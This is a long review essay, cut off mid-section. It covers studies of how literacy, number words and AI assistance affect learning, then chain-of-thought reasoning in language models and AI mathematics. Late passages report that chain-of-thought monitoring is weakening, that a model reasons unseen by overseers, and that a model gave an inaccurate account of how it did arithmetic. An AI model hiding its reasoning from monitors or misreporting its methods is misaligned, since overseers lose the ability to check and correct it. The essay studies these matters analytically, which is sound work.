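Levinson says that literacy "radically rewires the brain", and there is good evidence for something like this. In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults and 31 had learned as children. Better readers responded more strongly to written words in a region on the underside of the left half of the brain, and to spoken sentences in an area that handles speech sounds. People who had learned as adults showed most of the same changes. Xie and Alanwar point out that the effects extend to V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex.

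The region that responded to words responded slightly less to faces in better readers. Levinson takes this to mean that reading expands at the expense of face recognition, but a weaker response in one region doesn't show that better readers are worse at recognising people. Hervais-Adelman and colleagues (2019) scanned adults in India with varying levels of literacy and found no reduction in the response to faces.

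The late readers are the most informative group because they show that the changes do not require childhood schooling. However, they chose to learn, or had the chance to, and may already have differed from people who never learned. The more serious limitation is that the scans measured responses to words, speech and pictures, not reasoning. London taxi drivers who have memorised the city's streets also have measurably different brains, but that is not evidence that they are better at logic.

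### Counting without number words

The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues showed Pirahã speakers spools of thread and asked how many there were. When the experimenters started with ten spools and took them away one at a time, speakers used a word that earlier researchers had translated as "one" for as many as six spools.

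Next they asked 14 adults to match quantities of up to ten. An experimenter set out a row of spools, and the participant had to put down the same number of balloons. Participants were nearly always right when they could see the spools, because they could pair each balloon with a spool. They made more mistakes when the experimenter hid the spools or dropped them one by one into a can. Their answers were then roughly right, with larger errors for larger numbers. Frank and colleagues concluded that people can understand exact equality without number words, but need the words to remember an exact quantity once it is out of sight.

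Everett and Madora (2012) question the first half of that conclusion. They tested Pirahã in another village, who made mistakes with quantities above three even when everything was in view. Everett and Madora suggested that earlier number lessons in the village Frank's team visited might explain why people there did better. The Pirahã also differ from English speakers in many ways besides lacking number words. For example, they trade little and seldom need to count, so a lack of practice could account for some of the errors.

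A later experiment addresses much of this worry by taking number words away from people who have them. Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012) had English speakers do similar tasks while repeating aloud what they heard in a recording, which stopped them from counting under their breath. They began to make the same kind of errors as the Pirahã. This is the clearest result in the literature on older cognitive technologies, because the same people did the task with and without number words. It also shows that the words helped only while people could use them. A lifetime of counting had not given these people another way to hold eight spools exactly in mind, so they fell back on estimating.

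### Plato on writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people will stop exercising their memories because they will rely on marks outside themselves. He says they will also read a great deal without being taught, and so have "the show of wisdom without the reality", in the translation Scribner and Cole use. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words back.

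Plato made these complaints in writing, and he also distrusted an education based on reciting Homer. Some commentators on AI now quote the passage as a warning that applies to chatbots. Others, including Kallel and El Louadi (2026) in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, list it as the first in a long series of false alarms.

The complaint about unresponsive texts doesn't apply to a chatbot, which will rephrase an explanation as often as anyone likes. The other two complaints apply more strongly to chatbots than they did to books. Students who owned a scroll still had to read it, but they can now use a chatbot to submit a good essay on a book without reading either the book or the essay. Researchers can test both complaints by taking the tool away to see what people can do without it, and by asking people how much they think they have learned.

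### School mathematics with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam with no help. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their books and notes. Some also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a tutor based on the same model, which was instructed to give hints instead of answers and was given teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes.

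Each of these average scores, out of 100, is the average for pupils with books and notes plus the estimated effect of the tool.

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor more than doubled practice scores and made almost no difference to exam scores. Pupils who used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and pupils who used the tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. These results are quite close to Thamus's prediction that people who relied on writing would remember less and think they knew more than they did.

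An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the chatbot was also right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. If its wrong answers had misled the pupils, the harm should have been concentrated in exam problems that resembled the ones it got wrong. But errors of logic, by far the most common kind, sharply lowered practice scores and had no clear effect on the exam. The researchers concluded that the main problem was pupils relying on the chatbot instead of working the problems out themselves. Today's models rarely get school mathematics wrong, which would help with the practice problems but makes copying even more tempting.

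The exam came straight after practice, so the experiment can't show what the pupils knew a month later. It also doesn't show that the chatbot damaged any ability they already had. The most likely explanation is that the pupils who used the chatbot missed some of the practice the others got.

### Learning to program and doing fractions

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test on 52 programmers, most of them with several years' experience. All of them had to learn Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the average scores as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. (The gap in the paper is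 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points than 17.)

The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The groups' scores differed most on questions about finding faults in code. During the tasks, programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors and had to work out what caused them, while the AI group had run into a median of one.

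Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people had it write everything, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven people asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as programmers without AI. But the groups are tiny, and Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to them, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they are people who like to understand things.

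The researchers also had trouble keeping the comparison group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. They eventually switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Many online experiments probably have the same problem, undetected.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) used much larger samples, with 1,222 people across three experiments. In the first, Americans recruited online did 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

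That comparison was unfair, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could reach three by copying from the AI. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a short test everyone took beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with 71% for the AI group and 77% for the others. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found that people did worse after the AI was taken away.

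In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the AI.

| Main use of AI | Share of AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| None | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| *No AI available* | – | 77% | 7% |

The 6-point gap between the randomly assigned groups is more reliable than comparisons between people who chose to use the AI in different ways. People who had AI and ignored it did much better than people who never had it. An unused sidebar can't have taught them fractions, so they must have been better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups didn't differ significantly on the short test. Similar differences probably explain some of the low score among people who asked for answers, so the results don't establish that asking for answers does the harm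 or that asking for hints is safe.

These people also had little reason to try, since their pay didn't depend on their answers. They had just lost a tool that made the work easy, so a drop in effort over three problems may reflect annoyance more than a lasting loss of persistence.

### Essay writing and brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the most famous experiment on AI and thinking, but also one of the weakest. The researchers divided 54 people into three groups, which wrote essays with a language model, a search engine or no tools. The participants were mostly students at universities around Boston and wrote three essays over four months, with 20 minutes for each, according to The Decoder. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions. Those who had used the model wrote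 without it, and those who had used no tools wrote with the model.

Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the people using the model showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. They called this "cognitive debt", a harm that builds up when people let AI do their thinking.

In a comment on that paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a design like this would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The fourth session, the only one that could show a debt, had 18 people. They also object that the researchers ran up to a thousand statistical tests on the brain recordings without making clear how they allowed for chance findings. The count of "significant connections" included only connections that were stronger in one group than in another, so a low count doesn't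 mean that a group's brains were idle.

The quoting result is the easiest to understand, but people remember sentences they wrote better than sentences they didn't. Stanković and colleagues point out that the search engine group could quote their essays as well as the group with no tools, although they too had outside help. This doesn't fit the idea that all help adds to the debt. Low brain activity during a task may also just mean that the task has become easier, as long division does with a calculator.

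### Larger studies and better tutors

Some newer studies follow far more people for much longer, but without random assignment. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of records from a mathematics tutoring program, covering 3.2 million interactions. They concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. But the records don't show who used AI, so the researchers inferred its effect from changes in behaviour after chatbots appeared. FutureEd reports that Rismanchian suspects the same "cognitive surrender" in writing and science.

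PPC Land describes a 2026 working paper by Stromberg, Lei and Wu that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. Generative AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by about a third, while closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. The pattern closely resembles the one in Turkey, over a much longer period. However, pupils who turn to AI may already be losing interest or falling behind, and a study like this has to separate that from the effect of the AI.

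Other trials have found gains. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those who saw worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with under 2% for people who had no help. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, built an AI tutor into a program that made students keep practising until they got three answers in a row right. These students did somewhat better than others on a later test, but the gain was only marginally significant and was mostly on material they had practised. According to FutureEd's account, the tutor took students through their mistakes step by step, while students without it could see a worked example, which is easy to skim.

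### Years of writing and minutes of AI

The studies of older technologies and the trials of AI have opposite weaknesses.

| Study | Time with the technology | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Luria | Months to a few years of lessons | No |
| Scribner and Cole | Mostly years | No |
| Dehaene and colleagues | Mostly years | No |
| Bastani and colleagues | Four sessions of 90 minutes | Yes, by class |
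| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Around 15 minutes or less | Yes |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Three essays of 20 minutes | Yes |

The AI trials are better at showing what caused a difference, but they can't show what people are like after ten years of using AI. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which combines the results of many earlier studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer ones. But even the longer studies of students cover a small part of the time it takes to become a fluent reader, and institutions change more slowly still. Schools, courts and accounting offices reorganised themselves around writing over many generations, a kind of effect that trials like these would not have detected.

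Scribner and Cole tested whether writing improves abilities other than writing, while the AI trials mostly test whether people get worse at, or fail to learn, what the AI does for them. The equivalent test for writing would check whether people who own a text are worse at reciting it, and they surely are. The equivalent of the board game test for AI would check whether users improve at something close to what they practise. People who instruct AI agents all day, rather like Vai letter writers, have to explain things to a recipient that can't see what they have in mind. They may become better at explaining things to people too, but none of the trials above measured this.

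In both sets of studies, people mostly got better at what they had practised. Vai readers were good at assembling words from syllables because they had practised it, and programmers without AI were good at finding errors because they had practised dealing with them. Pupils who copied answers had practised only copying. This explanation is much more modest than the literacy thesis or cognitive debt, and it accounts for most of the results without supposing that writing or AI alters reasoning in general. It also explains why the design of a tool can matter more than whether people have AI, since a tutor that withholds the answer leaves the pupil with something to practise.

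### Whether past alarms were false

Kallel and El Louadi argue that people have raised the same fear about writing, printing, the telephone and the internet, and have been wrong each time. They think this should make us more doubtful of the next prediction of decline, but doesn't prove that AI is harmless. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the earlier predictions having been false, and hardly anyone tested them.

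Plato's claim that writing would weaken memory may well have been true. Nobody measured Greek memories before and after writing spread, but few readers today can recite a long poem, while Indian reciters with trained memories preserved the Vedic hymns by heart. The assumption that losing this skill would be a disaster turned out to be wrong. People could still look up the text, and they found other uses for the time they had spent memorizing.

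Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined the results of 79 studies to test the fear that pocket calculators would weaken pupils' arithmetic. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was the fourth grade, at about nine or ten years old, where long use seemed to hold average pupils back. The fear was mostly wrong, partly because teachers went on teaching arithmetic. It was most justified for children who were still learning the basic methods, which is roughly the position of the pupils in Turkey.

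Kallel and El Louadi do see an important difference in that AI can replace the reasoning itself, and Klowden and Tao draw a similar distinction. A pupil with a calculator still has to read the problem and decide what to divide by what, but a chatbot can do that too, in almost every school subject. The history of narrower tools is therefore weaker evidence about AI than the length of the list suggests.

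The list also leaves out alarms that proved justified. Bastani and colleagues mention that American aviation regulators advised pilots to use the autopilot less because they were losing the skills they needed when it failed. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall. But the doctors were already trained specialists, so missed practice while learning can't explain it.

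Whether a lost skill matters depends on when people need it. Someone who has forgotten a passage can open the book again, but a pilot needs to fly by hand just when the autopilot stops working. Programmers who check AI's code are more like the pilot, as long as people are responsible for catching its mistakes. Finding faults was the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

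## Written reasoning in language models compared with writing and grammar

Language models, like schoolchildren doing long division on paper, do better at many problems when they write down their working, but the reasons are partly different. Someone multiplying 347 by 28 writes down the intermediate results because they are hard to remember, whereas writing gives a transformer more steps of computation than it would have if it answered immediately.

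### A coin and five cups

When a transformer reads a question, it passes the numbers representing each token through a fixed stack of layers, then picks the next token from the result. It uses the same number of layers before its first token whether the problem takes two steps or two thousand, and the top layer can't send a result back to the bottom. But the token it picks becomes part of the text, so it enters the bottom layer when the model works out the next one. Each token the model writes therefore gives it another run through the layers and stores a result that it can read later.

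Suppose a coin starts heads up, and four people in turn either flip it or leave it alone. A model could keep track like this:

```
Start                  heads
Ada flips it           tails
Ben leaves it alone    tails
Cleo flips it          heads
Dev flips it           tails
```

To write each line, the model needs only the line above and the next person's action. Without the lines, it has to get from the question to "tails" in one step. *Chain of Draft* (2025) tested two models on 250 questions of this kind, where guessing would get about half right. Without written steps, GPT-4o got 73.2% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2%. With steps, both got every question right. They also got every question right when asked for terse notes, which cut the text by 68% for GPT-4o and 86% for Claude, so most of the usual prose was unnecessary.

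The coin problem has a shortcut, which is to count the flips and check whether the total is odd. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so a network can count them all at once. Following a ball under one of five cups while somebody swaps the cups in pairs is harder. If the ball starts in position 1, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 takes it to position 3. The same swaps in the opposite order take it to position 2. This is still easy on paper, since one only has to write down the ball's position after each swap.

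### What written steps add in principle

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much difference written steps can make. They started from a class of problems called TC0, which are solved by circuits made of "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half its inputs are 1, and any gate can have any number of inputs. A problem is in TC0 if such circuits can solve it with the same number of layers for every input length, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. These circuits can do many operations at once, but only a fixed number one after another.

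A transformer has the same structure. Earlier proofs showed that a transformer that rounds its numbers to a realistic precision can solve only problems in TC0 if it doesn't write out steps. The puzzles with the coin and with a ball under three or four cups are in TC0. Nobody has found a way to solve the puzzle with five cups in TC0, and most complexity theorists think there isn't one.

| Written steps allowed | What a transformer can solve |
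|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic: about ten for an input of a thousand tokens | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Linear: in proportion to the input | Anything a finite automaton can do, including the five cups |
| Polynomial: up to a fixed power of the input's length | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as it reads each symbol. The coin needs two states and the ball under the cups needs five. Polynomial time means that the number of steps an ordinary computer takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, as in sorting a list or solving a set of linear equations. Merrill and Sabharwal left open the possibility that a logarithmic number of steps gives a transformer slightly more power, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*,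 report that such a short chain doesn't enable a transformer to solve problems outside TC0.

To prove the result in the last row, Merrill and Sabharwal made a transformer imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time. A transformer can't erase a token, so it records each action of the machine in a new token, including what the machine wrote and which way it moved, much as a clerk adds entries to a ledger. To find what is on the current square, the transformer adds up the moves to get the machine's position, looks back for the last time the machine was there, and reads what it wrote.

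This construction needs a slightly idealised transformer. Its attention gives equal weight to the best-matching tokens and none to the others, each token can attend to earlier tokens but not to itself, and each layer can rescale selected parts of its input separately. The limits on what transformers can do do not depend on these assumptions.

The advantage of written steps also depends on the unproved conjecture that some problems solvable in polynomial time lie outside TC0. If TC0 contained them all, written steps would add nothing in principle. Researchers generally believe the conjecture, but Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question as open in August 2026.

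The theorems don't explain every benefit of chain of thought. They concern what a network could compute with ideal weights, which training may never find. Multiplication is in TC0, for example, so the theorems don't explain why a model might need written steps for 347 × 28. The written method is probably easier to learn, because each step is short and resembles many steps in the training text.

### Paper, time and inner speech

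Turing modelled his 1936 machine on a person calculating with a pencil on squared paper. A transformer that can write as much as it needs is therefore equivalent, in a fairly exact sense, to a clerk with plenty of paper. This equivalence is the best theoretical support for comparing chain of thought to writing.

However, no similar theorem limits what people can do without paper. Someone watching the five cups can follow the ball in their head for as long as they can concentrate, because they have to remember only one position at a time. They need time more than storage, and they can take that time without writing anything. A transformer gets extra time only by producing more tokens. The question also remains available to it as it works, whereas the students in Furst and Hitch's experiment struggled once the numbers disappeared from the screen.

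For short problems like these, chain of thought is more like talking to oneself than like writing. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) compares it to inner speech. Writing is the better comparison for long tasks, because a model may need an exact result from thousands of tokens earlier, and people can look back that far in a written text but not in their own thoughts.

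Chain of thought holds intermediate results, as the column method or a clay tablet does. Fang and colleagues put it in their grammar and logic stage, two stages after cuneiform, but it belongs with writing if judged by how it helps a model.

### From scratchpads to reinforcement learning

Researchers found the benefits of written steps before they had these theorems. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write their working in a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, a model learned to write that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 carried, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. The models trained on numbers of up to eight digits. On numbers of nine or ten digits, models with a scratchpad did better the larger they were, while those without one failed completely.

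Nye and colleagues suggested that, besides providing extra time and storage, written steps make small errors less likely to build up, because a model has to write a definite digit and can't pass on a mixture of 6 and 7. But models had to learn the method first. After training on only 374 real Python programs, a model that traced each program line by line predicted 5% of the results correctly, compared with 10% for one that answered directly. Tracing became much more successful with more training data.

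*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a large model could write out its reasoning without special training. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved 56.9% of a set of school word problems, up from 17.9%.

| Task | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating polynomials (Nye and colleagues, after training) | 31.8% | 50.7% |
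| Running short artificial Python programs (Nye and colleagues, after training) | 20% | 41.5% |
| School word problems (Wei and colleagues, PaLM) | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Wei and colleagues also tested why the steps helped. When they had the model write a row of dots before answering, it did about as well as with no steps. This fits the explanation above, because a dot takes up space but doesn't record a result for later use. Writing the steps after the answer didn't help either. Asking for only an equation helped with easy problems but not much with the harder set, apparently because the models needed ordinary sentences to interpret the question.

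Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. This is some evidence for the recapitulation claim, because general written reasoning depended on a good command of ordinary language. The dependence is weaker for narrow tasks, since Nye and colleagues taught addition to models with at most a billion parameters.

In these experiments, people decided what good working looked like, whereas reinforcement learning lets a model discover which steps lead to right answers. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates OpenAI's first convincing results to mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a cleaner measurement of the method's effect in January 2025. It took a model that had only learned to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers in a set format, with no worked solutions to copy. The model's score on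 a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it learned to write much longer chains of thought.

Reinforcement learning also seems to teach methods that carry over better to new problems. According to *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models trained to copy written solutions tend to memorise them, while models trained by reinforcement learning do better on problems longer than those they practised on. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI credits work on pre-training and alignment as well as reinforcement learning, so the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

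### Worked cases and general rules

Fang and colleagues compare chain of thought with grammar and logic because chain of thought gives people reasoning they can examine. But a grammar states general rules. Pāṇini's rule *iko yaṇ aci* covers every word that ends in one of four kinds of vowel, whereas a chain of thought would normally just report that *dadhi atra* becomes *dadhy atra*. A reader can check that case without learning what the network would do with the next one.

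In Constitutional AI, developers write down general principles for the model to follow. These resemble the rules in a school grammar, which tell pupils how they ought to write, whereas Pāṇini's Sanskrit grammar mostly described how people already spoke. To describe a language model in that way, researchers have to study its behaviour and the numbers inside it, much as grammarians study speakers who can't state the rules they follow.

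*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the network combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. This textbook rule is correct arithmetic but poorly describes the method the model used.

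The comparison with logic works better when people only want to check an answer. A valid proof establishes its conclusion however the mathematician thought of it. Similarly, someone can check a model's written multiplication regardless of whether the steps caused the answer. Whether they did matters only when people want to use the text to learn why a model did something or what it is likely to do next, and Aristotle's logic was never meant for that.

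### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. It is often at least partly faithful, since models get many answers wrong when they can't write the steps. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led a Google model to correct answers. They found that 48 were logically sound and that the other two had reached the right answer by coincidence. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a 2026 paper on school mathematics, also examines correct answers that come with invalid reasoning.

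A model's written steps are more reliable evidence of how it reached an answer when it needs those steps to get there. AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* describes experiments from 2023 in which chains of thought were more faithful when the models were smaller or the tasks harder. If a model can reach the answer without the steps, they may have little effect on it. If this pattern holds, the steps become less informative as models improve, at least for problems of a given difficulty.

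*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations, recommends reading models' reasoning as one of several safeguards, and warns that it is imperfect and may not last. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The written steps are still useful evidence about a model, but people can't treat them as a complete record of its reasoning.

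### Reasoning that people cannot read

Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers had already said in September that the model did less of its reasoning in visible text.

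This doesn't contradict the theorems, because a competition problem is short and a network with many layers can do a lot of computation in one run. The theorems imply only that, if the conjecture about TC0 is true, any fixed number of layers will be too few for some problems once they get long enough.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to more accurate text prediction before reinforcement learning begins, and to some changes in network design. An AI version of the literacy thesis would instead attribute the improvement to practice in writing out steps. Such practice may still contribute indirectly, because the text that models learn to predict contains many worked solutions.

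Some researchers build models that reason without words, feeding a list of numbers back into the model after each step instead of choosing a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that a transformer can do any fixed calculation chain of thought allows by running its layers repeatedly, with as many repetitions as chain of thought has steps. In principle, then, a model can take the extra steps it needs without using words.

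People can sometimes translate this hidden reasoning. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), researchers could often recover the expected steps from the numbers when a model answered correctly, but less easily when it answered incorrectly, which is when an inspector would most want to see the steps. People may also see reasoning that isn't there. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that some patterns researchers had taken for signs of hidden reasoning also appear in untrained models.

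Fang and colleagues were therefore right to expect that models would reason partly in forms people can't read. But they predicted compact formal languages with explicit rules, and nothing in this research resembles one. The hidden steps are lists of numbers without any known grammar, which is consistent with Silver and Sutton's account. The unreadable text that models have produced wasn't formal either. DeepSeek's model began to mix languages within a single chain of thought, and when the company rewarded its successor for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly.

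*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) concludes that researchers should study a model's hidden numbers first and not assume that the written reasoning faithfully reflects them. Xie and Alanwar go further and recommend that models use language to communicate but not to reason internally, though they accept that this would make models harder to audit. The benefit of grammar and logic was that people could inspect the rules, so this change would take AI away from that stage without bringing it closer to the next one.

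### Wolfram's comparison with Aristotle

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram compared language models with Aristotle in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023). A sentence can obey every rule of grammar and still be nonsense, such as Wolfram's example, "Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish." No traditional theory explains in general which sentences make sense. Yet ChatGPT rarely produces such nonsense, so Wolfram inferred that it had learned regularities in meaning in training that people had never written down.

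Wolfram regarded logic as a small part of these regularities, one that people have known about for two thousand years. For example, if all X are Y and this thing isn't Y, then it isn't X, whatever X and Y are. He imagined, half seriously, that Aristotle found such patterns by going through many examples of people arguing, and suggested that ChatGPT could have found them in the same way from text on the web. He hoped that people could eventually state the wider regularities as a "semantic grammar".

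Later research supports the first part of this argument. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that the middle layers of language models place text with the same meaning close together, even across languages. In the Anthropic study that traced 36 + 59, researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The internal features for "small" were largely the same in all three languages, as were those for "opposite", while separate features represented the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with ones for "synonym", the model gave a synonym instead, so these features affect what it writes.

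But a cluster of similar meanings is very different from a rule of inference. Aristotle stated his patterns so that other people could learn them, apply them to new subjects and argue about them. A language model's regularities remain spread over billions of numbers, and researchers have described only a few. In this respect the model is like a skilled speaker Aristotle might have listened to, and the researchers are trying to state the patterns, as he did. The model's training text included books on logic, so we can't conclude that it discovered syllogisms by itself.

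Wolfram expected ChatGPT to have trouble with more complicated formal logic, for the same reason it had trouble matching long sequences of nested brackets. He was describing a network that did a fixed amount of computation for each token and had little training in using written steps to do more. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to use written steps this way.

### Abstractions that come with a language

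Lupyan and colleagues offer a different explanation of why models learn so much from text. In their view, every language contains thousands of abstractions that earlier speakers worked out, and learning a word is much easier than inventing the idea behind it. Almost any child can learn to count, for example, though very few people could invent a system of exact numbers. A network that learns to predict text also learns these abstractions and much about how people relate them to one another.

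Lupyan et al. cite a study of people who lack number words and have difficulty representing exact quantities, even though the society around them uses numbers all the time. The Pirahã's errors might have come from seldom needing to count, but that explanation is less likely for people surrounded by numbers. Other experiments show that people learn a new category more easily when it has a name, and that interfering with language makes it harder for them to learn rules.

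The evidence from people who lose language is more mixed. Xie and Alanwar point out that people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what others are thinking. Lupyan et al. cite studies in which aphasia impaired reasoning with shapes and the ability to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour, but they agree that aphasia leaves people's understanding of other minds largely intact. Yet deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty understanding other minds. Language may therefore help people develop this understanding, even if they can later use it without language.

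Something similar could be true of models. A network might learn abstractions from text during training and then use them in hidden steps that contain no words, so the growth of unwritten reasoning doesn't count against Lupyan and colleagues' view. A better test would be to compare similar networks trained with and without language. Lupyan and colleagues predict that those trained without language would struggle with analogies and with reasoning about other minds.

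In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) thinks the history of AI already comes close to being this test, because only systems trained extensively on language have become good at reasoning across many subjects. He attributes this to the way language compresses information. Half a minute of very low-quality video takes about 2.5 megabytes, while *War and Peace* takes about 3, so a system that predicts text can concentrate on the facts people thought worth mentioning. Xie and Alanwar report that image systems trained without language now represent pictures as well as those trained with it. That weakens the case for training image systems with language, but it doesn't show that systems trained without it can reason about subjects as different as law and cookery.

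These arguments are about language, which is much older than writing. Children learn number words by ear years before they can read them. Developers train models mainly on text because people have written down and digitised far more language than they have recorded as speech.

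## Mathematics since 2024 as a test of the calculus and formal logic stages

If models ever replace ordinary language with Fang and colleagues' "calculus of thought", one would expect it to happen first in mathematics, because mathematicians already have formal languages and programs that check proofs written in them. AI systems have now produced enough mathematics to show how they use these tools. In the best-documented cases, a model wrote an argument in ordinary mathematical language, and the same model or another then translated it into a formal language.

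### From Lean to ordinary language at the olympiad

Fang and colleagues' main example was AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that AlphaGeometry's transformer and deduction engine both work from a symbolic description of the figure rather than a picture.

Suppose the sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too. If the engine gets stuck, the transformer might add D, the midpoint of BC, which takes some imagination. The rest is routine, because the triangles ABD and ACD now have AB equal to AC, BD equal to CD, and the side AD in common. The engine can deduce that they are congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal.

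AlphaProof divided the work similarly for algebra and number theory, with a neural network proposing steps and Lean checking them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. But experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

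A year later, Google DeepMind scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal (He, 2026, *Calabi-Yau at 50*). This time its system read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. So the company went from formal reasoning to ordinary language, the opposite of what Fang and colleagues predicted.

One likely reason is that a model reasoning in Lean can use only concepts that somebody has already defined there. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, is very large but uneven. He points out that in January 2026 it still had no definition of the Bessel function, which physicists use constantly. A model writing in English can mention Bessel functions, but in Lean it would have had to define them before starting on the problem.

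### A statement in prose and in Lean

Here is a small theorem in ordinary language:

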